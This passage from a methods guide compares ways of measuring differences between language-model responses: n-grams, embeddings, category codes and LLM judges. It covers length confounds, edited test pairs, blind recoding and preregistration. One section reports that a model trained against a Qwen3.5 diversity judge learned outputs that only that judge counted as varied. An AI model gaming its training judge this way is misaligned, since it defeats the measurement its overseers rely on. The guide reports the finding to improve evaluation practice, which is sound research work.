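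Both trends could be real, because newer models may agree more on what a response should cover while making different specific points. Qiu and colleagues read the results this way and warn that embeddings may increasingly overstate how alike models are.

Differences in length may also explain part of the rise, since the average difference in length between the models' responses grew by 31.5% over the same period. When one response is much longer, some of its sentences will have no close counterpart in the other, so the sentence-matching distance can rise even if the shorter response contains nothing new. The published trends use raw distances, so they don't rule this out. Calculating the two directions of the match separately would help, because extra length should mainly affect the sentences of the longer response.

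It is also somewhat uncertain how general the trends are. The researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling prompts but not models, and each year has only five models, whose sizes and designs changed between releases.

The same measures agreed when the researchers followed two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training. The embedding distance between the models was 0.252 after training on example responses, 0.172 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Sentence matching, BLEU and ROUGE-L also showed the models becoming more similar. This agreement is better evidence of convergence in content than the embedding distances alone, because BLEU and ROUGE-L don't use an encoder. However, the models grew more different in their use of headings and in their opening and closing phrases.

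### Recognising a real answer and telling models apart

A measure that passes one test may fail another. Krishnappa and colleagues showed this with *RECOM*, their comparison of five models' answers with human replies to 11,528 questions on Reddit. They tested whether each measure could distinguish a model's real answers from answers to other questions, and the five models from one another.

Both results are values of *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. For comparisons between models, this was the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

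Cosine similarity with the MPNet encoder separated real from mismatched answers very well, with a d of about 2, but no two models differed by even 0.1. BERTScore precision was much weaker at separating real from mismatched answers, with a d of about 0.8, but seemed much better at separating models, with a largest difference of 0.63. A researcher who wanted to rank the models might reasonably have chosen BERTScore.

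That choice would have been a mistake, because BERTScore precision was mostly measuring length. Each answer was scored only against the reply that matched it best. Questions typically had 14 replies, so there was a good chance that one of them covered nearly all the words in a short answer. The models' average lengths ranged from 11.9 words for Qwen2.5-7B to 32.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the ranking by precision ran almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest.

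### Controlling for length by regression

Krishnappa and colleagues removed the effect of length in four steps:

1. Pool the answers from all five models, which gives 57,640 scores with a word count for each.
2. Fit one straight line that predicts the score from the word count.
3. Subtract the predicted score from each actual score.
4. Recalculate the differences between models from what is left.

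Their averages show why this made such a difference. Rescaled precision was 27.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, a gap of 10.4 points, and Llama's answers were 20.9 words longer. A line that fell by half a point per word would account for the whole gap. After the researchers subtracted the actual line, the largest BERTScore difference between any two models was only 0.09 for precision, down from 0.63, and 0.11 for F1, down from 0.53.

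The researchers had to fit a single line to all models, because fitting a separate line to each would have made every model's remaining scores average zero, automatically removing all differences between models.

The pooled line can still remove too much. Its slope depends partly on differences between models, because their responses differ in length. If the model with the shortest answers were also the best, the correction would remove some of its advantage as an effect of length. With only two conditions of very different lengths, it could remove nearly the whole difference between them. A safer method is to estimate the slope from variation in length among responses from the same condition, then subtract only the part of each score predicted from length using this slope. The conditions' averages can still differ after this correction.

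The researchers made the mismatched pairs by shuffling the same answers among the questions, so the answers in the two groups had identical lengths. This ruled out length as the reason that real answers scored above mismatched ones, without a regression that assumes length has a linear effect.

One measure, MoverScore, still showed differences between models after controlling for length. It uses token embeddings to calculate how far the words of one text would have to move to become the words of another. Its largest difference between models was 0.37 before the control and 0.34 after it, so something other than a simple length effect separated the models.

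Three LLM judges gave no clear support for ranking the models by quality. They scored answers to 1,000 of the questions and easily told real answers from mismatched ones. The largest difference between models was only 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge, for how well an answer reflected the human replies. It was 0.40 to 0.57 for relevance to the question, but the judges rated the models with longer answers as more relevant, whereas BERTScore precision had favoured short answers. Verbosity had also helped to make one model look like an outlier in the pilot for the one-word census.

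Krishnappa and colleagues point out that when a measure finds only a small difference between models, the measure may be insensitive to quality or the models may be about equally good. All five models had between 7 and 10 billion parameters, and the study had no independent ranking of their quality. The judges' results fit the explanation that the models are about equally good. Testing whether the measure is insensitive would require models with a large, known difference in quality.

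The result is also little evidence of whether cosine similarity can detect a difference between two conditions, because *RECOM* compared each answer with human replies rather than with other models' answers. If one model names a strategy game and another a racing game, and the human replies mention each equally often, the two answers could score the same against the replies while being quite different from each other. Qiu and colleagues compared models directly and found that responses from two different models were on average 74% further apart, measured by embeddings, than two responses from one model.

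### The same solution in different words

Differences in content are easier to define for mathematical solutions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures can tell when two correct solutions use different approaches, in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They counted two approaches as different if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took different viewpoints, such as coordinates in one and classical geometry in the other.

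The researchers selected 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems, with about equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs. Two people judged each pair, from a group of 17 with degrees in engineering-related fields. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers decided the rest. With two options used about equally often, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Agreement was 91% on algebra but 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, so even whether two solutions use the same approach can be hard to judge.

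Bigram distance and cosine distance both overstated some differences between solutions and understated others. In one example, two solutions used the same property of a quadratic equation but different algebra. A third used another method but shared much of its notation with one of them. Both distances were greater between the two solutions with the same approach than between the two with similar notation.

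Lee and colleagues traced such errors to two causes. One is text that most solutions to a problem share, such as restated conditions and the format of the final answer. For the median problem, a word in a correct solution appeared, on average, in about 61% of the other correct solutions. Both measures were much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs on problems with more shared text.

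The other cause is paraphrase. To test it, the researchers produced three paraphrases of each solution that kept its approach. Light rewrites changed only local wording or notation, for example turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Heavier ones also changed the presentation, such as from wordy to compact. With both embeddings and bigrams, the light rewrites alone pushed same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs, and the heavier rewrites added little. An encoder may give similar embeddings to two ways of opposing a car ban and still place two ways of writing the same equation far apart.

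### Counting approaches in sets of solutions

Lee and colleagues then tested the measures on sets of four solutions to problems from a collection of 469 that could be solved in at least three ways. They had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions by approach. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which the two people had agreed, which implies that it matched the researchers' decisions on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. So the groups are reliable for clear cases but not for borderline ones.

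Each comparison had one set with more approaches than the other, and the measure passed if it gave that set the higher diversity score. Guessing would be right half the time. The test had three tiers:

| Tier | Less varied set | More varied set | Pairs with different approaches, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four solutions use one approach | Two approaches, two solutions each | 0 and 4 |
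| 2 | Two approaches, two solutions each | Three approaches | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Three approaches | Four approaches | 5 and 6 |

The five measures in this test included n-gram distance, cosine distance and a count of distinct equations. They did well in tier 1 and much worse in tiers 2 and 3. The pattern was the same with solutions from three models, and the conclusions also held with Claude Sonnet 5 in place of GPT-5.2.

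Part of this drop follows from the design. Each set has six pairs of responses. In tier 1, the more varied set has four more pairs that differ in approach than the other set, but in tiers 2 and 3 it has only one more. For measures that average distances over pairs, the difference to detect is about a quarter as large in tiers 2 and 3, so any noisy measure would make more mistakes there. The results in those tiers show that these measures are too noisy to detect a small change in the number of approaches, but not that they stop responding to approach once a set is varied.

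Comparisons of single pairs avoid this problem. Here a measure passed if it gave a greater distance to two solutions with different approaches than to two with the same approach. The results were in a similar range to tier 1 and varied widely between problems. Cosine distance did worst for all three models, and bigram distance did best for two of them. A more elaborate measure, using a language model to split each solution into steps and then comparing the steps' embeddings, did no better than bigrams overall.

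### When training changes how well measures agree

Two measures that agree on ordinary responses may stop agreeing after a model has been trained to score well on one of them. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to estimate the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. The estimate was 2.30 before training and 1.79 after training that rewarded only correct answers. When training also rewarded dissimilar wording, the estimate was lower still, at 1.52, although the score for dissimilar wording did not fall. That score rose later in training, and 80.6% of the rise came from pairs of solutions with the same approach.

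The researchers next rewarded variety of approach directly, with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge during training. GPT-5.2 played no part in the training and provided a separate check:

| Training reward | Approaches counted by GPT-5.2 | Approaches counted by Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correct answers | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Correct answers and varied approaches, as judged by Qwen3.5 | 1.43 | 1.66 |

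The extra reward left Qwen3.5's count almost unchanged but lowered GPT-5.2's by a fifth. The trained model had apparently learned to produce solutions that only Qwen3.5 classified as different. Researchers who compare training stages should therefore include a measure not used in training, and should not assume that measures that agreed earlier still agree.

### Condition averages and individual responses

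Agreement also depends on whether researchers compare individual responses or averages over many of them. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of getting varied responses from a language model. Their own method searches for ten system prompts that lead to different behaviour and picks one at random for each response. They tested all six methods with three models on four sets of prompts (12 settings) and measured diversity with embeddings, n-grams and an LLM judge.

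The average embedding and judge scores agreed well on large differences. The new method gave more diverse responses than ordinary sampling in all 12 settings by embeddings and in 11 by the judge's scores. The two measures agreed much less on which of the six methods was best. The new method ranked first in six settings by each measure, but only three settings were the same for both. On one set of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, the new method ranked first by embeddings, but the judge gave it 3.36 out of 5 and gave 4.38 to a method in which the model is repeatedly asked for a different answer within one conversation. The judge scored responses at only one temperature, while the embedding results covered several, which may explain some of the differences.

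Five LLM judges scored the same 950 responses for quality and for novelty, meaning how far each response departed from the model's usual answers. The responses came in sets of ten per prompt, and the judges also scored each set for diversity. They agreed most on novelty, with a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.654, followed by quality at 0.586 and diversity at 0.392. On this statistic, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

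These figures compare judges with each other, and the results for the 12 settings compare a judge with embeddings, so the difference between them is not a direct measure of what averaging does. But averages should usually agree more, because each measure makes its own random errors on individual responses and these tend to cancel. In the simplest case, two measures both record a real difference between conditions, and each adds independent noise of the same size. Their correlation across averages of n responses is then:

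correlation = variance of the real differences ÷ (variance of the real differences + noise variance ÷ n)

If the real differences have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 9, the correlation between the measures is 0.10 for single responses and 0.91 for averages of 90. Averaging improves the measures' agreement about the conditions but doesn't make them more accurate for any one response.

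A narrow range of responses also lowers agreement. All 950 responses came from one model using one method, so there were no differences between conditions for the judges to agree on. Krippendorff's alpha was much higher in *RECOM*, at 0.85 to 0.90, where the judges scored a mixture of real and mismatched answers. Krishnappa and colleagues note that alpha would have been lower within either group.

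The range affects automatic measures in the same way. Chen, He and their co-authors used Qwen3-1.7B's token probabilities to estimate how differently each pair of 50 system prompts made the model behave. They compared these estimates with the distances between the responses to 50 new questions. Across the four sets of prompts, the rank correlation was between 0.556 and 0.685 for embedding distances and between 0.252 and 0.709 for n-gram distances. The lowest value came from the set where the n-gram distances had the narrowest range, from 0.898 to 0.965, so there was little variation for the estimates to predict.

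The judges' low agreement on diversity shows that a single score for a whole set is noisier than an average, because a judge who reads ten responses and gives one score has made only one judgement. An average over the 95 sets would be more stable.

Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a shared sensitivity to length, or disagreements that come from measuring different things. The conflicting results for Llama-3.1-8B were already averages over about 100 prompts, so collecting more responses would probably not make the embedding and judge results agree.

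## Reading measures that point in different directions

When n-grams, embeddings and category codes give conflicting results, the pattern suggests an explanation but rarely proves it, because a fault in a measure can produce the same pattern as a real difference between the conditions. For each of five patterns, the table gives a likely explanation, a rival explanation, and a check that distinguishes them. "Differ" here means that the gap between conditions is larger than shuffling the condition labels usually produces.

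| Pattern | Likely explanation | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording differs, but embeddings and codes do not | The same content in new words | One condition adds text or markup | Strip the markup and calculate the overlap coefficient, which added text does not lower |
| Codes differ, but wording and embeddings do not | Positions changed within a shared topic | The coder makes different errors in each condition, or many responses lie near a category boundary | Have people recode a sample blind, then move the boundary |
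| Embeddings differ, but codes do not | Reasons, examples or tone changed, but positions did not | Length, layout or truncation moved the embeddings | Embed plain text of similar length, and code the reasons |
| All three differ, and so does length | The extra text shifted every measure | The content changed as well | Compare responses of similar length, and check which claims they share |
| None differs | The conditions give much the same answers to these prompts | The study is too small, or the measures miss the difference that matters | Calculate confidence intervals, and test the measures on pairs with a known difference |

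The rival explanations do occur in practice, as when ERNIE 4.5's verbosity and formatting distorted the embedding results in Parikh's pilot.

Finding no clear difference on a measure is informative only if the study could have detected one. If the 95% confidence interval for a difference runs from −0.01 to 0.03, the study has ruled out large differences on that measure, but an interval from −0.10 to 0.12 does not rule them out.

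### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer collects 200 responses to the car question before editing a system prompt and 200 after. The table shows two invented sets of results. The within-condition distances are averages over the two conditions.

| | Rewording case | Changed-position case |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram distance within conditions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bigram distance between conditions | 0.93 | 0.82 |
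| Cosine distance within conditions | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cosine distance between conditions | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Ban / no ban / other, before the edit | 70% / 20% / 10% | 70% / 20% / 10% |
| Ban / no ban / other, after the edit | 68% / 22% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Total variation distance | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In the rewording case, the edit changed the wording of the responses but not their positions. Two responses from the same condition share 20% of their bigrams on average, while two from different conditions share 7%. The distance of 0.02 between the category shares is smaller than the roughly 0.05 that sampling noise alone would produce with 200 responses from each condition. The cosine gap of 0.01 is also small, and new wording can move embeddings slightly even when the content stays the same.

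A change in length could make this reading wrong. If two responses have 100 bigrams each and share 33, their overlap is 33/167, or 0.20. If the edit makes responses four times as long, a new response might still share 33 bigrams with an old one, but the overlap would be 33/467, or 0.07. The bigram distance would rise to 0.93 even though the model had kept its old phrases and only added to them. The overlap coefficient would be 33/100 in both comparisons, which would show that the added length caused the rise.

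The model might also have switched from arguments about air quality to arguments about road deaths. The codebook records only positions, and the encoder may place all arguments about city traffic close together. Coding the reasons would test this. If the reasons had changed, the conclusion about positions would still be correct, but it would be wrong to say that only the wording had changed.

In the changed-position case, support for the ban fell by 30 percentage points while the responses kept the same topic and much the same vocabulary. The small gaps in the other two measures are consistent with this. Two random responses from the same condition have different codes 46% of the time before the edit and 58% after it, or 52% on average. Two random responses from different conditions have different codes 61% of the time, so this large shift in positions adds only 9 percentage points to the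 share of pairs with different codes.

This limits how large the cosine gap can be. If disagreeing pairs lie 0.22 further apart than agreeing pairs on average, the expected gap is 0.09 × 0.22, or about 0.02, which matches the table. The researcher can check this by comparing the distances of agreeing and disagreeing pairs within each condition. If disagreeing pairs are no further apart, the encoder is not detecting positions, and something else caused the gap.

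Coder error could make this reading wrong, but only if it were severe. If the true shares had stayed at 70%, 20% and 10% after the edit, the coder must have labelled 30 of every 70 post-edit "ban" responses as "no ban". If people recoded 50 of all the post-edit responses, they would find about 35 in favour of the ban in that case, and about 20 if the original codes are right.

Responses near a category boundary are a harder explanation to rule out. The edit may have turned "a ban would help" into "a ban might help, but the case is weak", which the codebook counts as "no ban". If a slightly looser rule for what counts as support brings the share in favour back to nearly 70%, the edit weakened the model's support without reversing it.

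### The order of the checks

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious:

1. Compare each gap with its own baseline.
2. Control for length and markup.
3. Read the pairs on which the measures disagree most.
4. Recode a sample blind.
5. Repeat the analysis with another encoder and another codebook.
6. Test each measure on edited pairs with a known difference.

An early check is to compare responses of similar length. If the bigram gap disappears, there is no conflict to explain. Researchers with time for a pilot should use it to test the measures on edited pairs, because an encoder that cannot detect the relevant difference is not worth using.

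Each measure needs a baseline from the same kind of text. *From Small to Large* (2026) used the same encoder to compare medical exam answers with the answer key, and models' reconstructions of exam questions with the original questions. Average similarity to a randomly chosen other item was 0.10 for answers and 0.21 for reconstructions, so a baseline from one task would have been wrong for the other.

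### Length and markup

Comparisons between models nearly always involve differences in length and layout. In Qiu and colleagues' study, two responses to the same prompt differed in length by an average of 486 characters when they came from the same model and 1,511 when they came from different models. In 8% of same-model pairs and 40% of different-model pairs, one response used headings and the other didn't.

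A short program can count formatting features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of which responses French users prefer, counts headings, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji. It first analyses formatting alone, then adds length and other language features, because a longer response may be more complete as well as differently presented. Separating formatting from length also helps when comparing conditions. If the difference between conditions remains after controlling for markup but disappears after controlling for length, the researcher still has to find out what the extra text contains.

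*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) shows why removing markup characters may not be enough. Two older Qwen models wrote plain paragraphs almost every time, while two newer ones produced bullets, section labels and a closing summary in about 63% of trials. The study therefore removes markup, then these structural elements, and counts the remaining characters. It also keeps the original responses so others can test a different cleaning rule.

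Controlling for length can reverse a result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had GPT-5.1 judge whether answers were faithful to the documents they drew on. Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones, but verbose answers scored higher after a correction for length. A shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The raw score is more relevant to someone who wants few errors per answer, and the corrected score is more relevant to someone who wants each claim supported.

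When length and content change together, checking individual claims can help separate the two effects. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), GPT-4o listed the factual claims in ordinary responses and looked for them in responses written under a constraint. Responses without bullet points kept 89% of the original length but only 58% of the claims, so shortening alone is unlikely to explain the loss. The analysis covered only eight prompts per model. A researcher comparing two conditions this way should also check how many claims reappear in a second response from the original condition, since that response will omit some too.

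Cases where the encoder truncates the text should be counted separately, because a much larger share of them in one condition than in the other could create a gap between the two. In *From Small to Large*, truncation affected 229 of 2,576 exam questions.

### Disputed pairs and blind recoding

The researcher finds the pairs worth reading by ranking all between-condition pairs by bigram distance and again by cosine distance, then subtracting one rank from the other. Pairs at one extreme have similar wording but distant embeddings, and pairs at the other have different wording but close embeddings. When comparing category codes with embeddings, the most useful pairs have different categories but very similar embeddings, or the same category but very different embeddings.

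Reading 20 pairs of each kind often reveals a cause that no summary statistic would show, such as a disclaimer that appears in only one condition. Because these pairs were chosen for being extreme, they exaggerate how common the cause is. The researcher should also count how often the suspected cause occurs in randomly chosen pairs.

For blind recoding, the researcher shuffles and anonymises the responses as before and also hides the original codes. Layout can reveal the condition, so the coders should work from plain text unless the category depends on layout. If the dispute concerns a change in category shares, the sample must include random responses from both conditions, because recoding only the disputed responses would leave out errors that no measure detected.

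LLM coders can work under similar rules. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three of them coded students' survey answers without seeing one another's output, the student's identity or the class section. All three assigned identical codes to 445 of 756 answers. According to the study, this agreement shows reliability, not validity against human judgement. So if an LLM judge produced the disputed codes, people should do at least some of the recoding.

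### Another encoder and another codebook

A gap that appears with one encoder but not another is weak evidence of a change in content. The evidence is stronger if both encoders show the gap, but they may share a fault. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Proxy Presumption* with a score for gratitude in online comments. They calculated the score in eight ways by combining two encoders, two ways of pooling token vectors, and original or simplified text. The eight versions agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85.

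Yet topic features based on word counts could predict 78% of the variance in a gratitude score, which shows that a stable score can depend heavily on topic. The score can still be useful, because words such as "thanks" are evidence of gratitude as well as of topic. Adding it to the topic and style features also improved the prediction of human gratitude labels. The researchers reviewed 17 influential papers that measured social concepts from text, and found none that fully ruled out explanations such as topic and style.

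Changing the codebook tests a different assumption. In the rewording case, coding the reasons given could reveal a change that the position codes missed. In the changed-position case, separate categories for firm and qualified support would show whether the edit reversed the model's position or made it more cautious. The researcher should apply the new codebook to every response in both conditions, because recoding only the condition with the surprising result would introduce a new difference between the two.

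### Testing the measures on edited pairs

A test that compares a paraphrase with a negated version confuses position with wording, because the negation keeps more of the original words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, avoids this with four kinds of edit. For "the city should ban cars from its centre", they might be:

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
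| Same position | "the city ought to ban cars from its centre" | "private vehicles do not belong downtown" |
| Opposite position | "the city should not ban cars from its centre" | "drivers deserve access to downtown" |

Comparing the rows within one column shows whether the measure detects position when word overlap is about equal. Comparing the columns within one row shows how strongly it responds to wording.

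Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, using pairs of short texts that expressed the same or opposite decisions. The score was the probability that a same-decision pair had a higher similarity than an opposite-decision pair, so 0.5 is chance. Comparing reworded agreements with lightly edited reversals gave a score of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning every reversal had a higher similarity than every agreement. With word overlap balanced, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, so some encoders could detect opposite decisions moderately well, which the first comparison had hidden.

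The balanced set had only ten pairs of each kind per task, so the results for individual encoders are rough. These results also do not mean that ordinary cosine scores are safe to rely on. One encoder in actual use gave a similarity of 0.96 to two instructions that differed in whether to withhold or administer a study drug.

Test pairs should cover more than negation. In separate tests of that encoder, changes from "must" to "should" and changes to quantities caused more trouble than negation, although Frias did not balance word overlap in those tests. For the car question, useful edits would include changing "should" to "could" and "all cars" to "some cars".

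It also helps if someone else writes the final test pairs. A rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap scored 0.75 on one set of pairs but only 0.53 on a set written in a separate session. Guessing would score 0.5.

Other studies have used edited pairs to compare measures. *MemWM* (2026) altered descriptions of simulated environments. A word-overlap score remained high, at 0.925 on average, when objects, places or other entities were swapped, while exact matching scored every harmless paraphrase 0. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) used 60 pairs of short software requirements to choose a measure. BLEU averaged 65 for paraphrases and 56 for requirements with different meanings. BERTScore separated the two groups much better with one encoder, at 85 and 60, but two larger encoders gave pairs with different meanings scores of 81 and 84.

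A language model can write the edits when there are too many to write by hand. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had models edit reference texts at six levels of severity, from a paraphrase to severe factual errors. They ranked automatic measures by how well their scores matched the severity of the edits, then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. The correlation between the two rankings reached 0.96 for answers to Czech questions but was as low as 0.04 for news summaries, depending on the model that made the edits. People should therefore check a sample of the edits, and the model that writes them should not also be the judge being tested.

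### Asking which response is the odd one out

Some pairs remain in dispute because nobody has defined how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) replaces this question with a comparison. An evaluator reads three texts about the same source and picks the one that differs most on a stated criterion, such as what a teacher asks a student to change. This is easier than deciding whether two texts are 60% or 70% similar.

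Experts picked the odd one out from sets of three comments by teachers and language models on mathematics lessons and student essays. Ten mathematics experts made 640 choices, and seven English experts made 458. The researchers compared these choices with the results of 36 automatic methods. LLM judges made the same choice five times per set, and the researchers converted the other methods' similarity scores into a probability for each comment. The table shows the average *Hellinger distance* between each method's probabilities and the experts' choices, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the maximum distance.

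| Method | Mathematics comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each text | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge did best on both tasks, but the comparison probably understates how well embeddings perform. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.8 with C. C is clearly the odd one out by these similarities, but the study's formula gives it a probability of only 0.36, and A and B 0.32 each. Raw similarities often lie close together, so the resulting probabilities will be about as far from the experts' choices as a uniform guess, even when the embeddings rank the texts correctly. An earlier version of *IDEAlign* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing rankings of pairs, and judges that picked the odd one out also did better there.

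LLM judges were also less sensitive to style than encoders. The researchers rewrote two informal comments in a formal style without changing their content. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82% with five encoders, but changed by no more than 5% with two LLM judges. Two comments are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

The judges were much less accurate when the experts found the choice difficult. For easy mathematics comments, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice 71% of the time according to the main text and 73% according to the appendix. For difficult ones, it matched 44% of the time according to the main text and 35% according to the appendix, compared with 33% for guessing. For difficult essay feedback, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each matched the experts only 25% of the time. The appendix's standard errors imply about 20 difficult sets per task, so these figures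 are imprecise, but they give little reason to trust a judge on difficult cases. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The mathematics results also lack a human ceiling, because they don't show how often a second expert would have made the same choice. A single expert seems to have judged each set, since a uniform guess can average exactly 0.650 only if all the expert votes for each set went to one text.

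Nam and colleagues recommend using LLM judges for triage, not as a replacement for experts. When measures disagree about a pair of responses from two conditions, a researcher could add a third response to the same prompt and ask a judge several times, with the order shuffled, which response differs most in its reasons. The researcher could accept the judge's consistent choices after spot-checking some of them. At least two experts would judge each remaining set, so that any disagreement between them is visible.

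This method is less useful for estimating a change in category shares. In the changed-position case, a set might contain two responses from one condition and one from the other, with each condition supplying the single response half the time. If evaluators pick the response whose position differs from the other two, and guess when none does, they would pick the single response about 39% of the time, compared with 33% if the conditions did not differ. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 500 choices, while coding the positions directly would take far fewer judgments.

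### Why an average hides the answer

*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) describes a common method for combining the measures into one score. The method rescales each measure to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, reverses the measures on which lower is better, and averages them, with unequal weights if some matter more.

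Averaging the measures can be reasonable when each one describes an aspect of quality and the user knows how much each aspect matters. Bigram distance and category shares describe different kinds of change, neither of which is better or worse in itself. Suppose the wording gap is three standard deviations above its baseline in one comparison, the position gap is three above its baseline in another, and the other two gaps in each comparison are at their baselines. Both comparisons average 1, although one edit changed the model's phrasing and the other changed its views.

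The weights can also decide which of two results looks larger. *TPBench* (2026) tested ways to shorten dialogues using two kinds of question. One method scored 0.480 on the first kind and 0.156 on the second, while another scored 0.178 and 0.309. The first method has the higher weighted average only if the first kind of question gets more than about 34% of the weight. Reporting the scores separately shows what each method does well without having to choose a weight.

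### Choosing the primary measure in advance

One objection to reporting several measures is that a researcher who wants to find a difference can pick whichever measure shows one. The risk grows quickly with the number of options. Three n-gram lengths, two encoders and two codebooks, each with and without a length correction, give 14 analyses. If these were independent and the conditions did not differ, the chance of at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold would be about 51%. Analyses of the same responses are correlated, so the chance would usually be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

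It is better to name the primary measure in advance and report all the others, whatever they show, than to use only one measure. A researcher who uses only one could still choose it after seeing the results. The research question should determine the primary measure. For a claim about positions, it is the difference in category shares, and a large bigram gap cannot replace it.

The psychologist Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends registering one or a few main comparisons before collecting the data. Other analyses count as exploratory, and the report discloses all of them, including prompts that the researcher tried and dropped. If there are several main comparisons, Lin suggests the *Holm procedure*, which works as follows for three tests:

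1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 3, or 0.017.
3. If it is at or below that threshold, compare the next with 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025.
4. If that also passes, compare the largest with 0.05.
5. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, only the smallest is significant after correction for the three tests, although all three are below 0.05. A single primary test doesn't need this correction. A claim that requires all three measures to show a difference doesn't need it either, because that requirement makes a false positive less likely.

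Registration does not help much if the researcher has already tried many judge prompts on the same responses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a stricter rule, under which the researcher fixes the whole procedure and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The paper uses claims that are false by construction, so any support for them must come from the choice of model or prompt. In a comparison of two fixed conditions, the researcher would use the new model only as the judge.

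The researcher will think of some useful checks, perhaps including a codebook of reasons, only after reading the responses. They can still report the results as exploratory and test them on new responses.

### Reporting checklist

- The research question, the primary measure, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the responses.
- The models, dates, settings and exact prompts, with the number of prompts and of responses per prompt.
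- The within-condition and between-condition distances for each measure, with the gap, its confidence interval and the permutation result.
- The category shares in each condition, both pooled and by prompt.
- Length, markup, refusals and truncated responses in each condition, and the results with and without controls for them.
- The n-gram settings, the encoder's version and input limit, the full codebook and any judge prompt.
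- Agreement between coders in each condition, and whether they worked blind.
- Results with a second encoder and a second codebook, and on edited pairs.
- Examples of pairs on which the measures disagree, with the rule for selecting them.
- Every other measure and comparison the researcher tried, the correction for multiple tests, and which results are exploratory.
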